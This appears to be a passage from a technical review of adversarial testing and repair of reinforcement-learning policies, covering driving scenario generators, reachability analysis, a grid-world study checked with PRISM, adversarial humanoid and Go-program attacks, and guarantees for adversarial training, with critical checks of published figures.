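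The risk estimate comes from a neural network that learns from collisions during the search. Since collisions are rare, Ruan and colleagues speed up its training with potential-based shaping, using a potential that rises as the cars get closer. Shaping shifts every learned value by the potential, so they add the potential back afterwards.

At each step, the training algorithm checks whether the crash is close to becoming unavoidable. If it is, the adversary learns only to make the crash easier to avoid. Otherwise, it learns only to increase the risk. Checking every step prevents many easy moments from offsetting a few impossible ones, as they could in an average over the whole episode. The threshold for being too close to unavoidable also changes during training, so the adversary learns to create situations that leave different amounts of room to escape.

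Ruan and colleagues tested the method in eight types of traffic situation, on three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. On average, 89.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, the best of seven other methods. In the two situations where they tested each signal by itself, both were necessary:

| Signal used | Collisions, red-light running | Collisions, right turn |
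|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 37% | 12% |
| Avoidability only | 75% | 74% |
| Both | 93% | 91% |

The high collision rates also reflect the tested policies, which observe only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle is in front. In 100 left-turn scenarios generated against a conventional automated driver, that driver crashed in 11 per cent and a system that uses raw sensor data crashed in 16 per cent. Two of the three policies trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 79 and 88 per cent of the same scenarios.

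A policy that sees so little may be unable to avoid a collision that is physically avoidable. The best evidence that most of these collisions were avoidable comes from retraining. Ruan and colleagues trained one of the policies further on generated scenes from eight routes and tested it on two other routes. Its collision rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent, or to 13.4 per cent when it was trained on scenes from ChatScene instead. A combined score that also covers progress and driving style rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so the policy did not avoid collisions simply by stopping.

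The advantage over ChatScene came mainly from lane changes and left turns, while ChatScene's scenes led to fewer collisions with obstacles. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each type of situation and tested each policy on only about 40 scenes. Those scenes came from the existing generators, not from an adversary trained against the new policy.

### Staying safe whatever the adversary does

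Whether a collision was avoidable depends on what a better policy could have done from the same state and how the adversary would have responded. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats this as a game between a controller and an adversary. Musau and colleagues describe it as a controller trying to keep a system safe under disturbances.

The calculation starts from a margin l(s), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failures. For two cars, it could be the gap between them. A run is as good as its smallest margin, since one collision is enough to fail. The controller tries to make this smallest margin as large as possible, and the adversary tries to make it as small as possible. If they act in steps, the margin that the controller can guarantee over the next k steps is

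V(s, k) = min( l(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′, k − 1) )

with V(s, 0) = l(s). Here a is the controller's action, d is the adversary's reply and s′ is the state that follows. In words, the guaranteed margin is either the margin now or the best one the controller can secure after the next step, whichever is smaller. If V is positive, some policy can avoid failure for k steps against every adversary that keeps to the allowed moves. If it is zero or negative, the adversary can force a failure.

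The rear-end tests by Kuutti and colleagues are an example. On the most slippery road, a follower that brakes fully at once loses only about 7.5 metres of the gap when the front car brakes from 30 to 17 metres per second. With a gap of 60 metres, the guaranteed margin is therefore about 52 metres, and any collision results from later decisions.

If the front car has already slowed to 17 metres per second while the follower is still travelling at 30, and the follower brakes at 3.9 m/s², the gap shrinks by 21.7 metres before their speeds match. A collision is still avoidable with a gap of 40 metres, but with a gap of 15 metres the front car can force one just by holding its speed. A developer can calculate V at every step of a recorded failure to find the last step at which it was positive. After that step, no change to the policy could have guaranteed safety, so the repair has to change what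 the policy does at that step or earlier.

These margins assume a controller that knows the whole state. The tested policy may have worse sensors, so a positive V does not prove that it could have avoided the failure. A negative V does not prove that the failure was unavoidable, because the formula assumes that the adversary sees each action before replying. Suppose an agent and its opponent must choose between two gaps at the same moment. The agent can get through half the time by choosing at random, but in the formula the opponent blocks whichever gap the agent picks, so the state counts as lost.

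For the two agents on the six-by-six grid, a program can store V in a table with 1,296 entries. A continuous system needs a grid of points, and the number of points multiplies with each added dimension. With 100 values per dimension, a system described by two numbers needs 10,000 points, and one described by six needs a trillion. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) puts the practical limit of such grids at six dimensions. Each car already needs four dimensions, two for its position and two for its velocity.

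Feng and colleagues approximate V with a neural network instead. Earlier work had trained such networks by penalising violations of the value equation, but a network could nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from the true values. Feng and colleagues therefore add training examples from simulation. For a random state, the program tries many sequences of control actions, records the smallest margin in each run and keeps the best sequence. It then repeats the process with variations of that sequence. The network first learns from these examples alone, then from the examples and the equation together, starting with short time horizons and gradually extending them.

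They applied this to a drone described by 2 numbers, a small racing car with 7, a quadrotor with 13 and an artificial system with 40, and report more accurate and reliable sets than earlier methods. Because the sets are still estimates, they correct for errors by testing the learned values on samples and adjusting the boundary of the safe set, which gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

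Their equations also contain a controller but no adversary, and the examples from simulation depend on the adversary's absence. If one sequence of actions keeps the simulated drone clear of an obstacle, the collision is avoidable from that state, apart from small errors in the simulation. With an adversary, a sequence that works against one of its behaviors may fail against another, so the program would have to find a safe reply to every move the adversary could make.

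## The three steps in one experiment: a grid world with moving adversaries

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, whose six-by-six grid has been the example so far, combined all three steps in one experiment. They tested a Q-learning agent against adversaries, tried two kinds of shaping and a change to how the agent picks actions, and checked the results with PRISM. One of these changes removed almost every collision, but the agent then almost never reached the goal.

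### Two patrols and an opponent that learns

The agent trained for 2,000 episodes in each run, with an adversary present from the first episode. There were three adversaries. One was the three-cell patrol from the earlier examples, and another followed a longer route that continued through (3,5) and (3,4). The third learned by Q-learning and earned reward only for collisions.

The longer patrol is easier to get past. The three-cell patrol stands on (5,4) once every four steps, and the five-cell patrol stands there once every eight. An agent that steps onto (5,4) at a random moment therefore meets the short patrol a quarter of the time and the long one an eighth. The measured collision rates for an agent that could see only its own cell were higher, at 40 and 20 per cent, but in the same ratio.

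The learning adversary caused collisions in 86 per cent of episodes. It had a large advantage because it started on (0,0), the agent's own start cell. If both move at the same time and the agent always moves right first, an adversary that also moves right hits it immediately, without needing to observe anything. The adversary benefits when their first moves match and the agent when they differ, so no fixed first move works for long for either of them.

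Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then let the agent see the neighbouring cells.

| Adversary | Collision rate, agent without sight | Collision rate, agent with sight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 86% | about 40% |
| Three-cell patrol | 40% | 7% |
| Five-cell patrol | 20% | 0% |

These rates cover the last 100 episodes of training, so they include collisions caused by random exploration. Giving the learning adversary sight as well made little difference (39 per cent with sight, 41 per cent without), and the later experiments used the version without sight.

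Giving the agent sight also changed its learning algorithm in a way that already partly repairs the agent. Whenever its preferred move leads into the adversary, the agent updates a separate Q-table as if it had already received a penalty of −100, and then chooses again. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring the value of the next cell, an entry of 89 falls to 89 + 0.1 × (−100 − 89) = 70.1. The agent then switches to another move if that move is worth 83, but still walks into the adversary if the next best move is worth only 60.

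### Three repairs and their collision rates

Against the patrols, Nouwou Mindom and colleagues considered the remaining collision rates low enough to leave alone. Against the learning adversary, they tried three repairs, each on an agent with sight:

- **Distance potential:** potential-based shaping that uses the agent's distance to the goal, counted in moves.
- **Collision potential:** potential-based shaping that uses the share of past moves in a cell that did not end in a collision.
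- **Second-best rule:** if the highest-valued action leads into the adversary, the agent takes the action with the second-highest value.

The second-best rule is a simple action filter. It looks one step ahead, applies only when the agent is not exploring, and does not change the reward. It checks only the adversary's current position, so if the agent and the adversary move at the same time with one empty cell between them, both can still step into that cell.

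At the end of training, the collision rate was 0.05 with the distance potential, 0.30 with the collision potential and 0.00 with the second-best rule, so the rule was the best repair judged by collisions alone.

The rewards point to a different conclusion. The paper reports each agent's total reward over training, and dividing that by the 2,000 episodes gives the average. It also reports the adversary's total, which is 100 times the number of collisions. The last column of this table is calculated from those averages.

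| Agent | Final collision rate | Collisions per run | Average reward per episode | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight only | 0.41 | 766 | −104.5 | almost none |
| Distance potential | 0.05 | 101 | 22.6 | at least 64% |
| Collision potential | 0.30 | 633 | −63.2 | at least 19% |
| Second-best rule | 0.00 | 1.4 | −100.2 | almost none |

An episode that reaches the goal earns at most 91, and one that fails earns −100 or less. If a share s of the episodes succeeds, the average reward is therefore at most

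91s − 100(1 − s) = 191s − 100

For the average to be 22.6, s must be at least 122.6/191, or 64 per cent. This assumes that the published rewards leave out the shaping term. If γ is close to 1, including the term would change this minimum by only about five percentage points, because the shaping rewards in an episode would add up to at most 10.

The agent with the second-best rule earned an average of −101 at the end of training. Since it had no collisions, this must be the total reward for an episode that times out, to within one step's penalty. If one episode in 20 had reached the goal by a shortest route, the average would have been nearly ten points higher. The agent avoided collisions by never reaching the goal, like the agents that waited when the collision penalty was too large. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues call the rule conservative and describe an episode in which the agent was heading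 for the goal, dodged the adversary and never got there.

The agent without a repair hardly ever reached the goal either. Its average at the end was −101.5, with a standard deviation of 0.86. A single arrival would have earned at least 1, about a hundred points more than the other episodes, and made the standard deviation far larger. So sight cut the agent's collisions from 86 to about 40 per cent of episodes, but the other 60 per cent ended in time-outs. Without sight, the agent may have reached the goal in up to 14 per cent of episodes. The rule then turned the remaining collisions into time-outs too. That may be useful in a car, where stopping is better than crashing, but the agent still cannot do its task.

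Even with the patrols, fewer collisions did not mean more reward. The agent with sight collided about once per run with the five-cell patrol and about 150 times per run with the three-cell patrol, but it earned less against the five-cell patrol (14.5 per episode, compared with 22.6). It must have lost more reward to detours and time-outs against the five-cell patrol.

Dodging may not fully explain why the agent with the rule never reached the goal. On an empty grid, a walker moving at random reaches the goal within 100 steps about 41 per cent of the time. The agent averaged −100.2 over all of training, so it hardly ever reached the goal even in the early episodes, before the adversary could have learned much. The shared start cell may be partly responsible, since both start in a corner with only two exits and the adversary is close to the agent from the first step.

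The distance potential clearly did best. Its agent earned an average of 29 at the end of training, which implies that it reached the goal in at least 67.5 per cent of episodes. About 5 per cent of episodes ended in collisions, which leaves up to 28 per cent that timed out, so most of its failures were probably time-outs.

It is less clear why a potential that contains nothing about the adversary should reduce collisions so much. Shorter episodes give the adversary fewer chances, but they would have prevented only some of the collisions, because the unrepaired agent tended to collide early. It lost about 4.5 points per episode beyond the 100-point penalty for any failure, and 38 per cent of its episodes ended in collisions, so these came after about 4.5/0.38 ≈ 12 safe steps on average. Shaping also changes which moves the agent tries first, and with two learners in the same corner, that may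 change what both of them learn.

### Problems in the published figures

Some of the results cannot be averages over 50 runs, although Nouwou Mindom and colleagues state that all of them are. The adversary earns 0 or 100 in each episode, so its total in every run is a multiple of 100, and an average of 50 such totals is a multiple of 2. The published total for the learning adversary against the unrepaired agent is 76,557.14, which is not a multiple of 2 but matches 535,900/7, an average over seven runs. This adversary's reward at the end of training, 28.57 with a standard deviation of 48.79, matches two collisions in seven runs. One figure for the three-cell patrol, 12.5 with a standard deviation of 35.35, matches one collision in eight runs.

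The totals for the repaired agents are consistent with 50 runs, so the comparison seems to be between 50 repaired runs and about seven unrepaired ones. If the published spreads describe differences between runs, the drop from 0.41 to 0.05 with the distance potential is still about six standard errors, too large to be chance. The drop from 0.41 to 0.30 with the collision potential is about 1.5 standard errors, so that potential may have had no effect.

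The final rewards for the collision potential are unusable. The paper gives the agent's average as 28.73, almost the same as with the distance potential, although the agent's total reward was falling during training. The standard deviations are 681 for the agent and 667 for the adversary, but a quantity that is always 0 or 100 cannot have a standard deviation much above 50.

### The potentials as printed

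The formula for the distance potential is

Φ(s) = Manhattan(s, g)

where g is the goal and the Manhattan distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two cells. There is no minus sign, so this is the mistaken potential from the earlier shaping example, which rewards steps away from the goal. With the ordinary −1 included, a step nearer earns −2.2 in that example and a step away −0.3, so at first the agent learns to prefer moving away.

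Such a mistake would slow learning but might not prevent it. Using a potential of this kind is equivalent to starting the Q-table with values between 1 and 10, and the reward of 100 at the goal outweighs these once it has spread back through the table. Still, it would be surprising if the best-performing repair pushed the agent the wrong way.

A missing minus sign in the paper seems more likely. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues describe their potentials as similar to those of Ng, Harada and Russell, who used minus the distance in 1999. The program may have used the opposite sign from the printed formula. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues refer readers to their source code, which would settle the question.

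The formula for the collision potential is

Φ(s) = r × p(s)

where r is the original reward the agent received at s, and p(s) is the share of moves made there without a collision. They describe it as an extra reward scaled by the probability of avoiding a collision, so safer cells should have higher potentials. But r is −1 in every ordinary cell.

| Share of moves without a collision | Potential as printed |
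|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0 |
| 90% | −0.9 |
| 50% | −0.5 |
| 0% | 0 |

The safest cells get the lowest values. With γ = 1, moving from a cell with p = 0.9 to one with p = 0.5 gives a shaping reward of −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4, so the agent gets a small reward for moving to a more dangerous cell. Replacing r with a positive constant would give the safest cells the highest values.

The effect on ordinary moves is tiny compared with the collision penalty of 100. The larger effect comes at the end of an episode, where the potential should be zero. At the goal r is 100, so the potential is up to 100 and the reward for arriving roughly doubles. In a collision r is −100, so the agent can lose up to another 100, and it loses most where collisions have been rarest. If the program followed the formula literally, the potential depended on what had just happened in a cell as well as on the cell itself, so the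 shaping was an ordinary reward augmentation and the theorem on optimal policies did not apply.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues explain the poor result differently. The adversary moves at every step, so a cell's past record is weak evidence of whether it is safe now. Suppose the agent has made 200 moves in a cell, 20 of which ended in collisions, so that p = 0.9. If the adversary starts waiting there and the next 20 moves all end in collisions, p falls only to 180/220, or about 0.82. This would be a problem even with the right sign. If the agent can see the adversary, a potential based on the adversary's current position would avoid the problem.

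### What the three properties measured

For the last step, Nouwou Mindom and colleagues built a Markov chain for each of the four agents facing the learning adversary. Each chain has 36 states, numbered 0 to 35, one for each cell the agent can occupy. They based each chain on the agent's Q-values over another 100 episodes after training, then used PRISM to check three properties.

| Property | Sight only | Distance potential | Collision potential | Second-best rule |
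|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always reaches the goal, with probability 1 | false | true | false | false |
| Probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of ever reaching the goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent with the distance potential passed, but its probability of 1 does not show that it reaches the goal quickly. In a finite chain, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1 whenever the agent cannot get stuck somewhere else, however long it takes. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of reaching the goal in every 100 steps, for example, needs about 1,000 steps on average, and about 2,200 for a 90 per cent chance of arriving. Real episodes end after 100 steps, so the second property is the one that matters.

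If the chain stays at the goal once it arrives, the first property adds nothing to the third. The formula they gave PRISM requires the agent to be at the goal again and again. In such a chain, this happens with probability 1 exactly when the agent is certain to reach the goal.

A 0.1 probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps does not fit the measured rewards, which imply that this agent reached it in about two thirds of its episodes. It is also well below the 41 per cent for a random walker on the empty grid. The chain evidently behaved very differently from the agent in training.

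One obvious possible cause is that the chain records only the agent's location. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* requires the Markov property for this kind of check, and the agent's location alone does not have it when an adversary is also moving. The location is enough in PRISM's tutorial example *Robot navigation*, where a single robot crosses a three-by-two grid and nothing else moves, so one variable from 0 to 5 describes the whole state.

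But merging states does not explain such a large gap if the chain was built by counting moves. In 100 episodes, for example, the agent might reach the goal in ten steps 67 times and wander for 100 steps the other 33 times. It then takes 67 × 10 + 33 × 100 = 3,970 steps for 67 arrivals, or about 59 per arrival. A chain that has the same move frequencies and returns to the start after each unfinished episode also takes about 59 steps on average to reach the goal. If the chain reached the goal within 100 steps only 10 per cent of the time, the other 90 per cent of attempts would each take more than 100 steps, and the average would be above 90 rather than 59.

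The error may instead lie in how the program turned Q-values into probabilities, for which the paper gives no formula. If four moves have Q-values of 89, 87, 87 and 85, probabilities proportional to these values are all close to 25 per cent, so the chain moves almost at random, whereas the agent takes the first move nearly every time. But proportional probabilities would not explain the zeros in the table. If every move had some probability, the agent could reach the goal from any cell, and all four agents would eventually arrive with probability 1. The other three chains must contain no route to the goal, so they cannot include random exploration either.

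Nouwou Mindom and colleagues define safe behavior as not colliding, but they measure safety by the probability of reaching the goal, and none of the properties covers collisions. The chain has no collision state, so it could not have been used to check for collisions. Depending on how the program recorded the last move before a crash, the chain either continues from that cell as if there had been no crash or treats the cell as a dead end.

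PRISM's *robot coordination* example shows what a suitable model looks like. Two robots, each a separate player, cross a grid in opposite directions and crash if they end up in the same square. A similar model of the six-by-six grid would need the 1,296 pairs of positions and a label for collisions. PRISM could then compute `P=? [!crash U<=100 goal]`, the probability that the agent reaches the goal within 100 steps without crashing first. A second query, `P=? [F<=100 crash]`, would give the probability of a collision within the same limit. The agent with the second-best rule would have a low probability of collision but also a low probability of reaching the goal, which can't be seen from the collision rate alone.

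*An abstraction-based method to check multi-agent deep reinforcement-learning behaviors* expresses the safety constraints in the logic that PRISM uses and checks them on a simplified model of the whole system. The simplification keeps the calculation manageable when several agents act at once.

### What the experiment left untested

The experiment applied each repair from the first episode of a new agent's training, while the adversary was also learning. It did not use the adversary to find failures in a frozen agent, or retrain an agent that already had failures. The results therefore compare four ways of training an agent alongside an adversary, and do not show whether shaping would correct bad behavior that an agent has already learned.

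Nouwou Mindom and colleagues also did not train a new adversary against any of the repaired agents. A low collision rate can mean that the agent is hard to hit or that the adversary never learned how to hit it. The adversary facing the second-best rule caused only about 1.4 collisions in 2,000 episodes, so it received almost no reward to learn from. The adversary facing the distance potential caused about 100, which gave it more to learn from, but still far less than the 766 collisions against the unrepaired agent. They did not test the repaired agents against the patrols or on another grid either.

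They conclude that none of the four scenarios is safe for the agent, even though one agent passed all three properties, and that the learning adversary withstood their repairs. They propose making the agent deceive the adversary next, so that the adversary cannot predict where the agent will go. This addresses the weakness that the shared start exposed, since an agent that varies its first move is much harder to copy. In *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, Ružejnikov and Guy instead have the agent predict the adversary. Their agent keeps a probability estimate of the adversary's policy, updates it during play and plans its moves accordingly, so it can respond when the adversary changes its behavior.

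## Whether a repair generalises

In the grid experiment, no repaired agent had to face an adversary trained against it after the repair. A repair generalises if it also prevents failures other than the ones that prompted it. Developers can test this with a ladder of increasingly demanding tests:

1. Replay: the repaired policy faces the same failure case again.
2. New cases: it faces the same adversary in episodes that played no part in the repair.
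3. Fresh adversary: it faces an adversary that the tester has trained from scratch against the repaired policy.
4. Changed conditions: it faces another kind of adversary, or an environment that differs from the one in training.

Throughout, the policy must also still do its ordinary task as well as before.

Suppose an adversary on the grid always waits on (5,4), and the agent's usual route to the goal runs through (5,3) and (5,4). After a little retraining, the agent no longer moves right from (5,3), so it passes the replay, but it still moves down from (4,4) to (5,4) and collides in new episodes that bring it to (4,4). With more training, it avoids (5,4) and enters the goal from (4,5), which ends all collisions with this adversary. A fresh adversary then learns to wait on (4,5), and the collision rate returns to 100 per cent. Teaching the agent to look at both cells and use the free one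 may defeat a single adversary, but two adversaries can block both cells. An agent that keeps its distance until the 100 steps run out might avoid collisions in all these tests, but it no longer does its task.

Replaying the adversary's recorded moves exactly can make a failed repair look successful, because a policy that arrives one step later than before may escape by accident. Letting the adversary react to the repaired policy is a harder test. Replays are still necessary after the policy has beaten a new adversary, because that adversary may not have found the old failure.

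### Retrained humanoid robots

An early test with fresh adversaries used simulated humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied several two-player games, including one in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a finish line. Other researchers had trained the players for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which a policy practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of that. They rewarded the new blocker only at the end of each game.

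The ordinary blocker won 48 per cent of its games against this runner. The adversary won 87 per cent, although it lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed value, the runner won 99 per cent of its games against the same adversary. The failures were therefore mostly avoidable, since a policy with the same body could have succeeded by ignoring part of its input. Unfamiliar behavior alone did not cause them, because a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time.

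Gleave and colleagues trained one runner further against the adversary only, and another against a random mixture of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. Both repairs cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But the first runner could no longer play effectively against the ordinary blocker, and the second lost to that blocker in 57 per cent of games, up from 48 before the repair.

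They then trained a new adversary against each repaired runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had before the repair. So the repairs worked against the original adversary but not against new ones, and they also reduced performance on the ordinary task.

The new adversaries won differently, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the repair did protect the runner against opponents that confuse it without touching it. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the repair probably did not create the weakness. The first search had already found an easier way to win, so it did not go on to find this one. This result comes from only one game and one original runner, but it shows why a low failure rate against the old adversary is weak evidence of how the runner will do against others.

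### Go programs after three kinds of repair

Go programs are a harder test of the same idea, because they play far better than any human. In 2023, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97 per cent of games. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then captures the ring. Amateurs can beat this adversary, and beginners can easily learn to defend against the trick, so the failure is avoidable.

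Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained such rings. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved program, for nine rounds.
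- They trained a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was the cause.

The table shows how well adversaries trained against the repaired programs did. A program's "visits" measure how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Repaired program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
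|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

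The original adversary never beat the program after its first repair. After further training against the repaired program, the adversary won up to 92 per cent of games. The developer then added positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues found another variant that beat the updated program.

After nine rounds, the program beat all eight earlier adversaries, but not the ninth or the one trained separately. All the adversaries in those rounds used some form of the ring attack, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender. The repair therefore did not generalise even to close variants of the failure it was meant to remove. The original adversary also beat the vision transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, despite never having trained against it.

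These repairs did make some attacks require more computing. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, where it stopped improving after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor. The original adversary had won 97 per cent at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired program. At 256 visits, however, the new adversary was winning over 60 per cent of games after 500 days of computing, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program.

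Each of these adversaries started training from an earlier adversary, or an early version of one, rather than from scratch. This doesn't matter when the search succeeds, since the failure exists however the tester found it. But when the search finds nothing, the adversary may be stuck near an old attack. In the nine rounds, three adversaries did rather poorly against the programs they trained against, which made those programs look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all three programs. Before concluding that a repair holds, a tester should train adversaries from several starting points, including random ones.

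Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing compared with finding a new one. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, but finding attacks would first have to take less computing.

### Driving policies tested on other scenarios

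Results for driving policies are more encouraging, although most of the tests are less demanding. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, built a generator called SAGE, which alters recorded traffic so that another car threatens the tested one. They trained two versions of the generator, one that favors collisions and one that favors realistic driving, and mixed their network weights:

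θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_real + λ · θ_adv

The other car drives realistically when λ = 0 and as aggressively as the method normally allows when λ = 1. Nie and colleagues gradually raised λ while training a driving policy on the generated scenes, and made those scenes more frequent.

They then tested the policy on scenes from two other generators. One, CAT, selects dangerous paths from a model's predictions of how the other car might move, and the other follows fixed rules. The table gives the percentage of test scenes that ended in a collision.

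| Policy trained on | SAGE scenes | CAT scenes | Rule-based scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| Rule-based scenes | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| CAT scenes | 37 | 30 | 39 |
| SAGE scenes | 31 | 31 | 33 |

Every policy trained on adversarial scenes collided less than the one trained on recorded traffic, whichever generator produced the test scenes, so at least part of the improvement carried over to another kind of adversary. Each policy did best on scenes from its own generator, so testing only on those scenes would exaggerate the benefit. The policy trained on rule-based scenes completed 57 and 56 per cent of the route in the last two columns, against 67 and 64 per cent for the policy trained on recorded traffic, so it avoided some collisions at the expense of completing the route. The SAGE-trained policy completed 68 and 66 per cent.

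This comparison does not include a new adversary trained against the finished policy. The best policies still collided in about 30 per cent of scenes, and Nie and colleagues do not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

Training on scenes that no driver could survive wastes effort and may make a policy drive too cautiously. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore trained their generator to prefer solvable scenes. They counted a scene as solvable if a rule-based driver could complete at least 85 per cent of the route without a collision. That driver knew where every other car would go, so a policy with ordinary sensors may still be unable to avoid a collision in a solvable scene. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 to 0.1 per cent. A second network predicted which scenes the current policy would fail, and the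 program chose those more often for training.

| Training | Crashes, normal scenes | Route completed, normal scenes | Crashes, adversarial scenes | Route completed, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT scenes | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable scenes | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

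Mei and colleagues tested the policies on 98 traffic situations they had kept out of training. The policies also did better on the ordinary task, unlike the retrained runners. The adversarial columns may also test another kind of adversary, depending on which generator produced those scenes. The evidence that solvability helps is weaker than the evidence for the whole method. Switching from CAT to solvable scenes reduced the crash rate in normal scenes by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

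Other repairs concern false observations. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an adversary can alter what a simulated car observes in at most 5 of the 30 steps of a left turn, so it has to learn which moments matter most. The driving policy and the adversary take turns training. Much as Wachi did with failed episodes, the program stores attacked steps separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also penalises the policy for reacting very differently to an altered observation than to the original.

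With the default size of alteration, 0.03, the policy collided in 3.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 31.8 per cent for the best alternative. The rates were 4.4 and 50.5 per cent at 0.05, and 38.7 and 61.3 per cent at 0.07, so the protection weakened sharply between those two sizes. The figures at 0.07 call for some caution, because each method's collision rate equals the other's success rate, with the same spread of 0.29. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, but it matters because the headline claim, a reduction of at least 22.66 per cent, is the difference in percentage points between these two collision rates.

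Wei and colleagues also changed the traffic density and removed the limit on the number of attacks, and report that the advantage largely remained. Without attacks, neither the repaired policy nor an ordinary PPO policy ever collided, but the repaired policy drove about 15 per cent slower, at 11.0 metres per second instead of 13.0.

In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2021) used a search for violations of a temporal-logic requirement as the adversary, instead of a neural network, and trained braking and cruise-control policies against the violations it found. They report fewer violations in test scenarios than for policies trained without an adversary or with a neural-network adversary. This supports generalisation to new scenarios, but testing the repair against a fresh adversary would require a new search against the finished policy.

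The driving results do not contradict the humanoid and Go results, because the tests measure different things. A test on scenes from another generator measures the policy's average performance across a broad set of difficult situations, while a new adversary searches for the situations where the policy is weakest. A repair can greatly improve the average without improving the worst case. Driving adversaries also have less freedom if they have to stay on the road and move plausibly, so repairs may hold up better in driving, but testing this requires a new adversary.

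### When the repair and the test use the same data

A search for failures can also produce training data for a repair. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler et al., 2024) uses fuzzing, which generates many test inputs by randomly changing earlier ones. The method first searches for situations in which the policy behaves unsafely. It then uses fuzzing again to find sequences of actions that handle those situations safely, and trains the policy on these examples, so no human has to demonstrate the right behavior.

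A later test shows more if its cases are independent of those used in the repair. Suppose a search finds 100 dangerous situations, the developer uses all of them in the repair, and the policy then passes all 100. The developer cannot use the rule of three to conclude that the policy fails in less than 3 per cent of such situations, because it was trained on these same 100. If the developer instead uses 70 for the repair and keeps 30 for the test, passing all 30 puts the failure rate below about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, for situations of the kind that this search finds.

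Even this split can fail if situations in different groups are too similar. Two start states one step apart in the same run are almost the same test, so both should go into the same group. The 30 test cases also come from a search against the old policy, so they may miss new weaknesses in the repaired one. The developer should therefore also run a new search from the beginning against the repaired policy. Once a case from that search is used in another repair, it is no longer an independent test.

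### A guarantee for adversarial training

Experiments can only show that particular adversaries failed, but in some settings a theorem covers all of them. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, measure a policy by its exploitability, which is minus the return that it earns against the strongest allowed adversary:

Expl(π) = −min V(π, α)

The minimum runs over all adversaries α, and V is the expected return of policy π against α. Lower exploitability is better. If a policy and its adversary learn at the same speed, they may cycle, like the agent and adversary that keep switching between (5,4) and (4,5). Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary learn much faster, so that the policy always trains against an adversary close to the worst one for it.

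They prove that, after T rounds of training, the average exploitability satisfies

(1/T) · Σ Expl(πₜ) ≤ min Expl(π) + δ

for any chosen error δ > 0, provided that T is large enough. The required T grows only polynomially with 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1 − γ). In the version where both sides take small steps, the policy's step size is proportional to δ⁸ and the adversary's to δ⁴. For δ = 0.1, the policy's steps are then 10,000 times smaller than the adversary's, ignoring constant factors, so the training can be very slow.

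The proof assumes that both policies are tables with a separate probability for each action in each state, so it does not cover neural networks. The required T depends on a coefficient that compares how often the agents visit each state with how often episodes start there. On the grid, every episode starts with the agent on (0,0), so the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound. A developer could avoid this by giving every state some chance of being the starting state of a training episode.

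The theorem also guarantees only the most robust policy, which may still fail often, like the agent that collides half the time in the example with two gaps. The bound applies to the average over all policies produced during training, so the method outputs one of them at random.

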